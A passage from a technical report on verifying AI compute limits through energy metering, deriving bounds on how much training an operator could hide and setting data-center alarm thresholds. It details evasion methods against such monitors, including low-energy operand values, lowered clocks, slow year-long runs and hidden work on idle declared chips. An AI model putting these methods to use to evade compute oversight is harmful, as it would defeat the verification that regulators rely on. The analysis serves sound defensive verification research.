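External meters have errors too, because they also record conversion losses and the power used by fans and pumps. Under the 80 Plus Titanium standard, a server power supply must be at least 96% efficient at half load but only 91% at full load. The loss can therefore grow faster than the useful power as a server gets busier. Enskat and Wiesner compared the built-in sensors of two GPU models with external readings for the whole machine. The sensor and external readings rose together almost perfectly, separated by a constant gap for the power used by the rest of the machine, so a verifier could subtract that gap under steady, cooperative conditions.

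An uncooperative operator can change the gap, as some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises did. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues do not subtract a fixed overhead. If the verifier always allowed 200 watts for fans and other equipment, the operator could slow the fans and use the saved power for hidden work. Separate meters on the fans, pumps and chillers would replace part of this allowance with a measurement.

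### Estimating operations without a declaration

A 2026 experiment tested how much a verifier could learn from measurements without seeing the program at all. It used two NVIDIA V100s, an older data center GPU, joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. Instead of predicting energy from operations, the estimator worked backwards:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead) ÷ energy per operation.

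The formula's inputs were the cards' power draw, memory activity and NVLink traffic. The experimenter ran 91 versions of a small language-model training program with different widths, depths, batch sizes and other settings, then discarded three that kept the GPUs less than 80% busy. The remaining 88 ran ten times each. The experimenter used a random two-thirds of them to set the formula's constants and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 200 random divisions. The true operation counts came from a tool in PyTorch.

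| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three inputs | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three inputs | 10.4% |

The formula became more accurate when power was its only input, which the experimenter found encouraging because power is the easiest of the three inputs to measure from outside. However, every run was 16-bit training on busy GPUs, so the energy per operation probably varied little. A formula using only power might be much less accurate across different number formats or types of work.

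The experimenter then tried five ways of misleading the system, each limited to twice the GPU time of honest training. Pauses in a run made the monitor count it as four runs, but much shorter pauses did not, and neither did a lower power limit. Unusual model shapes and very large batches worked better. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimator missed 41% of the operations. If an agreement allowed 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an operator who hid 41% of its operations could perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and appear to comply. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest work but the easiest to mislead.

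These figures are a rough guide at best. The same person designed the estimator and attacked it. That person knew more about how it worked than an operator might, but had less time and fewer ideas than a state's engineers. The readings came from the cards' own sensors, and the rules did not allow the attacker to interfere with them. Nobody has checked whether the most deceptive configurations would produce a useful model. The lower power limit may also be harmless only in this setup, given the 20% energy saving in the *Green500* tests.

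### What the readings give away

Better measurements can expose information that the operator has a legitimate reason to keep secret. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) showed in *Energon* that power and temperature readings can reveal a model's architecture. They recorded these readings from an NVIDIA A40 GPU about seven times a second for two minutes at a time while it ran publicly available models, then trained a neural network to recognize the traces. The network identified a language model's family with 89% accuracy on average. Within two of the families, it always identified the right version by its number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another). Accuracy for the families stayed at about 89% when another program ran on the same GPU.

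The network was distinguishing among models in its training data, which is much easier than working out an unknown design. The models were also small and ran on one GPU, so a building meter that measures the combined power of thousands of chips would presumably reveal far less about any one model. Still, Kimpson's probe takes almost 30,000 times as many readings per second as Chaudhuri and colleagues used, so a company would have good reason to object to a rival government keeping its recordings.

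The usual defenses against this leak don't suit verification very well. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported it, NVIDIA replied that customers with sensitive work should disable telemetry, but a verifier can't let the operator disable its meter. Chaudhuri and colleagues also suggest switching at random among altered versions of a model to disguise its architecture. That would blur the power trace, but it would also make the verifier's prediction less accurate.

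A better approach is to record only what each test needs. Comparing total energy requires one number per declared interval, and an hourly total contains very little information about a model's design. Recognizing training requires more frequent readings, but these could stay inside the building, where a device would analyze them and release only the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites an arms control precedent, CIVET, which analyzes radiation from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the meters' logs on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and that the operator be allowed to open a random sample of meters to look for hidden functions.

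Deleting the detailed readings prevents the verifier from reanalyzing them when someone discovers a new way to disguise work. For network traffic, *A system overview* proposes that the operator keep the data, the verifier hold only hashes, and an isolated system inside the facility analyze random samples. The same arrangement could work for power readings, although storage would limit how much detail the operator could keep. At the H200 probe's sampling rate, each chip would produce about 35 gigabytes a day.

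## How much hidden computation a matching energy total allows

An operator can run extra work and still match the declared energy total whenever the declared work uses less energy than the verifier has to allow for. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation could be hidden in this gap, then measured the quantities involved on NVIDIA A100s. They express the hidden-compute bound (β) in "machines", where one machine is the number of operations the chip could perform at its published peak, in the declared number format, over the whole observation.

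With a trusted meter and a confirmed number format, β is 1.16 machines. It can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. Several further checks and assumptions reduce β to 0.059 machines.

### Why one total fits many workloads

Suppose a chip spends 1,000 joules on arithmetic in ten seconds. It performed 500 trillion operations if each used 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or twice as many if each used 1 picojoule. The meter reading would be the same in both cases, and so could the power at every moment, because the chip could perform twice as many 1-picojoule operations each second. The verifier can therefore narrow the number of operations to a range but can't calculate it exactly.

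Baker and colleagues warned that a power reading might give only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one. The operator could then account for the reading by showing results that match one of the options.

The width of the range depends on how much the energy per operation can vary. In the A100 tests, it varied about 25-fold, from 0.786 pJ for operations on 8-bit integers that were all zeros to 19.5 pJ for operations on 32-bit floating-point numbers chosen to keep the circuits switching.

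| Cause of variation | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 | Measured |
| Location of the data | 1.04 | Measured, for work dominated by arithmetic |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed, for a supply within 10% of its usual voltage |

The values matter because a circuit uses energy mainly when a bit changes between 0 and 1, and multiplying zeros by zeros leaves the bits in much of the chip unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) also found this effect. In one 64-bit multiplication benchmark on an A100, the values alone changed the chip's power draw by up to 67%. The higher-power case also ran about 4% slower, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), so each operation used roughly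 74% more energy. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues in which the values changed power by nearly 40%.

### The energy budget

The verifier wants to know how many hidden operations, H, could accompany D declared ones without causing an alarm. The recorded energy has three parts:

measured energy = r<sub>dec</sub>D + r<sub>hid</sub>H + E<sub>0</sub>

Here r<sub>dec</sub> and r<sub>hid</sub> are the average energy per declared and per hidden operation, and E<sub>0</sub> is the overhead. The verifier raises an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that an honest operator could have used:

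r<sub>high</sub>D + E<sub>0,high</sub>

where r<sub>high</sub> is the highest plausible energy per declared operation and E<sub>0,high</sub> the highest plausible overhead. Putting the three parts into this condition and rearranging shows how many hidden operations can pass:

H ≤ [(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>dec</sub>)D + (E<sub>0,high</sub> − E<sub>0</sub>)] ÷ r<sub>hid</sub>

To hide as much as possible, the operator would run the declared work at its lowest cost (r<sub>low</sub>), keep the overhead at its minimum and choose the cheapest hidden operations. If ΔE<sub>0</sub> is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead, the limit becomes

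H ≤ [(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>)D + ΔE<sub>0</sub>] ÷ r<sub>hid</sub>

The last step is to divide by M, the number of operations in one machine. The declared utilization, h = D/M, is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work needs. In machines,

energy limit = sh + b,

where s = (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>)/r<sub>hid</sub> and b = ΔE<sub>0</sub>/(r<sub>hid</sub>M).

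The slope, s, comes from uncertainty about the declared work. The more work an operator declares, the more computation it can hide, because the verifier has to allow for the highest energy use for every declared operation. The intercept, b, comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so it remains even if the operator declares nothing.

Measuring for longer would average out random noise in the meter but wouldn't lower this limit. An operator who keeps the overhead low for a week saves seven times as much energy as in a day, but the chip's capacity over the week is also seven times as large.

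### The capacity limit

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work at utilization h takes up at least that share of the observation, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by its peak speed in the declared format, then

capacity limit = γ(1 − h).

An A100's published peaks are 624 trillion operations a second for 8-bit integers and 312 trillion for 16-bit floating-point numbers. If a 16-bit declaration hides 8-bit work, γ is therefore 2, and half of the observation period would be long enough to hide a full machine's worth of computation.

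Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. The energy limit rises with declared utilization and the capacity limit falls, so β is highest where they meet. The operator decides how much work to declare, which means the verifier has to plan for that peak. Setting sh + b equal to γ(1 − h) gives

h\* = (γ − b)/(s + γ) and β\* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ),

where the asterisks mark the worst case.

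### Working through the A100 figures

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator declares 16-bit work and that the verifier can confirm the format. The declared work then costs 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations cost at least 0.51 pJ, and the range of overhead is 41.2 watts wide. Because the length of the observation cancels out, the intercept needs only the overhead range in watts and the peak speed:

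- s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26
- h\* = (2 − 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42
- β\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% utilization, the chip performs about 131 trillion declared operations a second. A chip doing only the declared work might need 288 watts for these operations and 101 watts for overhead, so the verifier has to accept readings of up to 389 watts. An operator trying to hide work might need only 144 watts for the same operations and 60 for overhead. The remaining 185 watts or so would power about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, or roughly 1.16 machines. The chip would also have just enough time for them, since 58% of 624 trillion is about 360 trillion.

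### How the measurements were made

For the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, which takes about 17 billion operations. They repeated the multiplication for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy used by the number of operations. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values. The tests in the declared 16-bit format gave the range of 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation.

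Measuring the energy of hidden work required a different experiment. A chip that is already on draws idle power whether or not the operator adds work, so a hidden operation adds only the extra energy it causes. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated this extra energy by 0.26–0.39 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues instead used ten-second windows that all began with the same declared work, followed by a varying amount of hidden work and then idling. Energy rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of hidden operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit numbers. The researchers used the lower ends of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because a low estimate can only make the bound more cautious. All the hidden values were zero, which uses the least energy.

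For the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took five readings in each of five idle states. The lowest was 62.9 watts, from a cold chip with no program loaded, and the highest was 96.2 watts, from a chip that had just finished heavy work. Allowing 5% for meter error at each end widened the range to 59.8–101.0 watts. Using the median for each idle state would have given a range only 23.9 watts wide, because the highest draw soon fades. They kept the highest reading because an operator can put a chip into that state deliberately, and the meter doesn't show which idle state the chip is in.

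Kimpson and colleagues took the capacity ratio from NVIDIA's published peak speeds instead of measuring it. In their own tests, the chip reached 247 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 308 trillion in the 8-bit format, a ratio of only 1.25. With those speeds, the bound would be 0.91. It would be 0.66 if the hidden work also had to use the 16-bit format, since it would then run no faster than the declared work and use more energy. They consider this restriction likely for secret training of a frontier model, because they don't think 8-bit integer training could produce one.

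### Hiding work in a laboratory test

The formula combines the worst case for every quantity, and perhaps no real schedule of work can reach them all at once. To measure how much computation a real schedule could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared two kinds of ten-second run on another A100. Both did the same amount of declared work. The honest run used values that made this work take more energy, then sat idle. The cheating run used values that made it take less, and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit arithmetic. It passed if its energy stayed below the honest runs' average plus three standard deviations.

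| Declared utilization | Hidden work that passed (machines) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

At 10% utilization, the average energy of the two runs differed by only 0.9%. The largest disguise passed, but its highest-energy repeat was less than 1% below the threshold. Above about 24% utilization, the hidden work needed to match the energy took more than ten seconds.

The formula allows 0.72 machines at 21.6% utilization, so the disguise reached a little over half of the limit. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the overhead. In these runs the expensive declared work cost 1.84 pJ per operation, the cheap declared work 0.82 and the hidden work 0.54. The savings on the declared work would pay for

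0.216 × (1.84 − 0.82)/0.54 ≈ 0.41 machines,

which is everything the run hid. It apparently gained nothing from the 0.26 machines that the formula allows for overhead. A more skillful operator might use some of that allowance too. The true worst case for an A100 therefore lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

The test provides less evidence about useful hidden work, because at 0.54 pJ per operation the hidden arithmetic used almost as little energy as multiplying zeros, which trains nothing. The disguise also depended on running the declared work with values that take unusually little energy to process. In a separate 16-bit test, ordinary random numbers used about as much energy as the pattern designed to switch the most bits, so an operator doing real work for customers would probably have much less energy left for hidden work. But the meter doesn't show which values the chip processed,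 so the verifier has to allow for low-energy values until it checks them.

### Why re-execution needs a clock reading

Re-execution can provide that check, because the verifier measures the energy of the same work on the same data. If the verifier's chips behaved exactly like the operator's, the uncertainty about the declared work would disappear and the bound would fall to 0.26, all of it due to overhead. Real chips differ slightly, so Kimpson and colleagues leave an uncertainty of 0.05 pJ per operation. With that uncertainty, the slope falls from 2.14 to about 0.10 and the bound from 1.16 to 0.34.

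However, the reduction depends on knowing the operator's clock speed. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, so the operator could do the declared work with less energy than the verifier used and still produce the same results. The verifier could not determine the clock speed from those results.

Take declared work that costs 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage. With the assumed factor of 1.5 for voltage, it could cost as little as 1.46 pJ at the lowest. The slope would then be 0.73/0.51, or about 1.43, and the bound would be

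2 × (1.43 + 0.26)/(1.43 + 2) ≈ 0.98.

Re-execution would have improved very little on the verifier's earlier figure of 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues likewise find that the bound stops improving at about 1 without a clock reading.

Other researchers have measured how clock speed affects energy use, setting the clock with standard NVIDIA software that an operator could also use. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that a language model running on an A100, whose maximum clock speed was 1.41 gigahertz, used the least energy to process prompts at around 1 gigahertz. Above that speed, the higher voltage increased the energy needed for the same work, while at much lower speeds the job took so long that idle power added up. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, found nearly the same best speed, 0.99 gigahertz, for a molecular simulation on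 an A100.

A slower clock also makes arithmetic take longer, which the formula ignores. At 1 gigahertz, arithmetic would take about 1.4 times as long as at full speed, leaving less of the observation period for hidden work. Even if the operator got the full voltage saving at that speed, the lost time would lower the bound only from 0.98 to about 0.85.

### What an attested clock reading would need to include

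With a trustworthy record of the clock speed, the verifier could re-execute the work at the same speed, or measure it at several speeds and interpolate. Afzal and colleagues fitted simple curves of power against clock speed for scientific programs on four GPU models, and the curves were typically within 1% of the measured power and always within 1.8%. An error of that size would fit inside the allowance of 0.05 pJ, which is 2–5% of the energy used by the declared operations.

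Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, show how much this kind of information can improve a prediction on the newer B200. They tested several ways of predicting the energy of large matrix calculations while the chip was running at its power limit:

| Method of prediction | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed energy per operation | 5.9% | 25% |
| Separate costs for arithmetic and data movement | 2.3% | 10.5% |
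| The same, plus measured voltage at each clock speed | 0.95% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus more detail on data movement | 0.69% | 2.4% |

Liu and colleagues counted the data movements with the B200's own hardware counters. A verifier couldn't trust those counters on the operator's machine, but it could get similar counts by re-running the work on its own B200.

A single number for the clock speed would not always be enough. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that most hardware has separate clocks for computing and memory, both of which users can set. Liu and colleagues found that the two pieces of silicon in a B200 can run at different speeds. They also tested an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that switches between two voltage-to-clock-speed relationships as its temperature changes. A record for that card would need to include the temperature, or preferably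 the voltage.

The clock speed can also change during a job, because a chip's firmware slows the clock when the chip reaches its power limit. A B200 going from idle to full load runs 13–21% faster for the first few hundred milliseconds than it does afterwards. The signed record would therefore have to cover the whole declared interval. With only occasional readings, the operator could change the clock between them.

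No chip on the market appears to sign such a record. Kimpson and colleagues suggest two alternatives, neither of which is ready for use. The data center could fix its clocks at an agreed speed, though the verifier would still need a way to confirm that they stayed fixed. Or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

### Ruling out the cheapest hidden work

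After re-execution, the bound depends mainly on the overhead and on how little energy a hidden operation can use. The figure of 0.51 pJ is for multiplying zeros, which no one would have reason to hide. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted it to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. It used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ per operation, depending on the shape of the layer. If every hidden operation uses at least 2.53 pJ, each spare joule can power only a fifth as many operations, and the bound falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

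They also narrowed the range of overhead by leaving out the readings taken before the program and its data had loaded, because a chip that is busy throughout the observation can't be in the cold state that gave the lowest idle reading. This reduced the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the bound to 0.059.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound (machines) |
|---|---|
| Energy total and declared number format | 1.16 |
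| The above, plus re-execution with an unknown clock speed | About 1 |
| The above, with the clock speed and location of the data known | 0.34 |
| The above, with hidden work limited to the two measured layer shapes | 0.071 |
| The above, with a cold chip ruled out | 0.059 |

The assumption about hidden work lowers the bound the most and is the hardest to justify. Kimpson and colleagues call it a case study and don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. Their test ran a layer on text without training it. The layer also used more energy per operation than the most energy-intensive 16-bit multiplication in their other tests (2.19 pJ), which suggests that better-optimized code could do useful work with less energy. The A100 training jobs that Enskat and Wiesner measured used about 1.44 pJ per operation. With that figure for hidden 16-bit training, the bound after re-execution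 would be about 0.12 instead of 0.071.

Measuring the overhead directly would be safer, since it doesn't require guessing what the operator wants to hide. If the meter's 5% error were the only remaining uncertainty, the range of overhead would shrink to about 8.5 watts. Combined with re-execution at a known clock speed, this would give a bound of about 0.14, even if the hidden operations used only 0.51 pJ each. Adding the assumption about hidden work would lower the bound to 0.030.

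### Testing the other assumptions

These figures assume that the declared work really ran, and the bound is almost worthless if it didn't. In the example at 42% utilization, an operator who skipped the declared work could spend nearly 330 watts on hidden operations, enough to keep the chip busy with 8-bit arithmetic the whole time. Re-execution can confirm that the declared results are correct, but not necessarily that the chip computed them during the observation. Baker and colleagues point out that a malicious program could load results that were prepared earlier and hidden in its data. As a partial defense, they suggest requiring training code to have the standard structure of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, and replacing the operator's backward pass with one that the verifier knows to be valid.

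The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect. This is nearly true, since the laboratory meter in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* would misread 389 watts by at most about 2 watts. Fans and power supply losses matter more, because every extra 10 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the bound of 0.34 machines by about 0.06.

Kimpson and colleagues avoided that problem by using the energy counter inside the chip, but the counter's accuracy is uncertain. Their 5% allowance matches the error Yang and Adámek found when they compared NVIDIA's power readings with an external meter, although the energy counter may work differently. An error that scaled every reading by the same percentage would cancel out of the bound, because the slope and the intercept are both ratios of energies. At a real site it would not cancel, because the verifier would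 compare readings from its own meter with energy figures calibrated on the chip's counter.

The 0.05 pJ allowed for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's is also uncertain. It is based on a 2–3% spread among the A100s tested. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues tested most of the GPUs in several large computing clusters and found that speed varied among GPUs of the same model by 8% on average and by up to 22%. If energy also varied by 8%, the uncertainty would be around 0.16 pJ and the bound would rise from 0.34 to about 0.5. Kimpson and colleagues get a similar figure, 0.54, when they allow 0.2 pJ for chips from different manufacturers.

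Software can also cause differences of this size. Liu and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication program for the B200 that used 5.6% less energy than the best one in NVIDIA's library. An operator who declared the library version but ran the more efficient one would save more energy for hidden computation than the 0.05 pJ allowance covers. The verifier therefore needs to rerun the exact program the operator used, which it could identify from an attested program hash.

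The A100 dates from 2020, and newer chips have different weak points. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) gives the B300's published peaks as 150 trillion operations a second for 8-bit integers, 2,250 trillion for 16-bit floating point and 4,500 trillion for 8-bit floating point. Hiding work in 8-bit integers would therefore make little sense on this chip, but an operator could use 8-bit floating point, which again runs twice as fast as the 16-bit format. Developers have already trained large models in 8-bit floating point, so a verifier can't safely assume that hidden training would use 16 bits.

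Some chips support formats faster than 8-bit. On the RTX PRO 6000, 4-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of 8-bit, according to *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). If 8-bit is twice as fast as 16-bit, the capacity ratio is 4. With the A100's energy use per operation, that would raise the bound from 1.16 to about 1.56, and 4-bit operations would probably use less energy as well.

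The type of declared work matters too. Kimpson and colleagues measured multiplications dominated by arithmetic, not the memory-heavy work of a chatbot that serves few users at once. Such a chatbot has a low declared utilization, which leaves the chip plenty of time for hidden work. Its energy per operation is also hard to predict. If the verifier couldn't tell whether a chatbot needed 150 or 250 watts per chip, the 100-watt gap alone would be enough to power 0.63 machines' worth of the lowest-energy 8-bit arithmetic. Re-running the chatbot with the declared batch sizes would narrow that gap, but again only if the clock speed is known.

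The bound uses only the energy total. Second-to-second changes in power might rule out some disguises, because a real chip can't change its power draw or clock speed arbitrarily fast. Kimpson and colleagues use the regular cycle of training for a separate test. The bound also covers only a single chip. At a real site, the operator could choose how to divide declared and hidden work among thousands of chips, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the formula for that case as an open problem.

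## Setting an alarm threshold for a whole data center

The bound of 0.059 machines applies to a single chip. For a whole site, an inspector has to decide how many megawatts above the prediction should trigger an investigation. This threshold depends on the size of the training run the inspector should catch under the agreement and on how accurately the verifier can predict the site's power. The site and error budget below are invented for illustration.

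| Feature of the site | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing load, without cooling | 100 MW |
| Power per accelerator, with its share of the server | 1.4 kW |
| Accelerators | About 71,000 |
| Useful operations per accelerator | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second |
| Observation | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds |

The illustration roughly represents a site full of H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, and the illustration adds a little for network equipment. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, while Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach around 50%.

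In 90 days each accelerator performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> useful operations, and the whole site about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Size of training run | Accelerators for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | About 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | About 320,000 | 450 MW |

More efficient servers would make a run harder to notice. At the 1.1 kilowatts per chip assumed in the opening example, the smallest of these runs would draw only 3.5 megawatts.

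### Thresholds in current law

The two smaller sizes match thresholds that lawmakers already use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

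Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York passed frontier AI laws earlier, but New York's doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that a proposed US federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 100 times as many.

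These laws don't cap training. The three state laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. Size may matter less in future rules. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Negotiators looking for a limit would still probably start from figures already in law. Their choice would make a large difference to a verifier, because a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take up almost half of the example site, while one of 10<sup>25</sup> would use less than a twentieth of its power.

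### The error budget

Suppose the operator has declared enough work to account for the full 100 megawatts. Even if the operator is honest, three errors could make the reading differ from the prediction after 90 days.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Meter calibration | 0.5% | The looser of two common accuracy classes for billing meters |
| Energy used by the declared operations | 1% | Enskat and Wiesner's average error when they fitted each number format and batch size separately |
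| Fans, processors, power-supply losses and other overhead | 1% | A guess, which good metering inside the site might justify |

Nobody has published an error budget measured at a working data center, and the 1% figures are optimistic. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so the verifier combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

√(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5%, or 1.5 megawatts.

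This is the standard error, a measure of how far honest readings typically fall from the prediction. If honest readings follow a bell curve, 5% of them will be more than 1.645 standard errors above the prediction. A verifier who can accept a false-alarm rate of 5% would therefore set the threshold about 2.5 megawatts above the prediction.

A hidden run that adds exactly 2.5 megawatts would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to push the reading below the threshold as above it. To keep missed detections to 5% as well, the verifier needs another 1.645 standard errors between the threshold and the run. The smallest excess it can reliably detect is therefore

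(1.645 + 1.645) × 1.5 ≈ 4.9 megawatts.

That is enough power for about 3,500 accelerators, which could perform 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is slightly smaller and would set off the alarm about 91% of the time. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on undeclared accelerators would almost certainly set it off.

Changing the assumptions shows where improvement would help most:

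| Change to the example | Smallest detectable excess |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 MW |
| A perfect meter | 4.7 MW |
| Both 1% errors reduced to 0.5% | 2.8 MW |
| False-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5% | 6.0 MW |
| Metering the whole building, including 25 MW of cooling predicted to within 4% | 6.1 MW |

The calculation also assumes that the operator doesn't know whether the prediction is too high or too low. But an operator may know its site's power use better than the verifier does. If it worked out that the prediction was 1.5 megawatts too high, it could add hidden work that draws almost 4 megawatts and stay below the threshold every time.

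Kimpson and colleagues assume the worst value for each quantity rather than relying on chance. If the three percentages were firm limits, their method would add them directly, giving a threshold of 2.5 megawatts that no honest site could cross. Only an excess above 5 megawatts would be certain to cross it. The two approaches give nearly the same answer here, but with many small independent errors the worst-case method would give a much higher threshold.

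### Errors that shrink with time and errors that don't

Observing for longer reduces random errors. Suppose the example site's power also varies by 3% from day to day for harmless reasons, independently each day. Over 90 days the average would be off by 3%/√90, or about 0.3%, which adds very little to the 1.5% from other sources.

The three errors in the budget don't shrink this way. A meter that reads 0.5% low today will probably read 0.5% low tomorrow. If the verifier's estimate of energy per operation is too high, it is too high for every chip on every day. Some errors average out only over a long enough period. The 1–2% daily swing in training speed that Meta noticed would largely cancel over whole days, but a similar effect between summer and winter could last for the entire 90 days.

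| Length of observation | Smallest detectable excess | Operations possible with that power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.0 MW | 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 7 days | 6.2 MW | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 days | 5.3 MW | 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 90 days | 5.0 MW | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 year | 5.0 MW | 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Most of the benefit comes in the first month. After that, the detectable excess hardly falls, but hidden operations keep accumulating, so an operator could escape detection by training more slowly. Spread over a year, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only 1.1 megawatts and would have about an 18% chance of being detected at the 2.5-megawatt threshold. The operator might lose much of its hoped-for advantage, though, since a model that takes a year to train could be out of date when it is finished.

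To reduce the lasting errors, the verifier has to find their causes. It could swap the site's meter for another from time to time, or calibrate its energy predictions on a random sample of the site's own chips. Comparing the site with its own past would cancel any constant bias, but it would also cancel any secret training that had been running from the start, because that training would be part of the baseline.

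### Hidden work on chips that are already running

So far the hidden run has used undeclared accelerators, each of which adds its full 1.4 kilowatts to the meter reading. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, that is 3.5 picojoules per operation. Work hidden on declared accelerators with time to spare adds less energy per operation. The verifier's prediction already includes those accelerators' idle power and their share of the server's power, so the meter reading exceeds the prediction only by the extra energy the hidden operations use.

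One megawatt over 90 days is about 7.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> joules. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the figure from the single-chip calculation for a layer of a language model running on real text, this would pay for

7.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (2.53 × 10<sup>-12</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

At 0.76 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure for 16-bit arithmetic, one megawatt could power about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months. That is enough for the entire smaller run, and one megawatt is well below the alarm threshold.

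| Where and how the hidden work runs | Energy per operation | Excess for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared accelerators | 3.5 pJ | 4.5 MW | 91% |
| Idle declared chips, language-model layer on real text | 2.53 pJ | 3.3 MW | 70% |
| Idle declared chips, typical A100 training | 1.44 pJ | 1.9 MW | 34% |
| Idle declared chips, multiplying zeros in 16-bit | 0.76 pJ | 1.0 MW | 16% |

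The third row, which uses the average from Enskat and Wiesner's training jobs, is probably the most realistic, and the last row is a limiting case. All three figures for declared chips come from A100s, and newer chips use less energy for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, so a threshold in megawatts would need regular revision.

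The smaller run would use only 4.5% of the site's normal computing capacity over the 90 days, and a service with fewer users at night could easily leave that much unused. An agreement could make hidden work easier to detect by requiring operators to switch off idle servers. An operator would then have to restart servers to do the work, which would add their full power draw to the reading.

### Applying the single-chip bound to the site

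The hidden-compute bound offers another way to estimate how much the site could hide. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 990 trillion operations a second, so 71,000 of them could perform about 5.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. That is one "machine" for the whole site. Multiplying it by the bounds derived for the A100 gives:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound (machines) | Hidden operations at the site |
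|---|---|---|
| Energy total and declared number format | 1.16 | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The above, plus re-execution with the clock speed and data location known | 0.34 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The above, with limits on the type of hidden work and a cold chip ruled out | 0.059 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The above, with overhead measured directly | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

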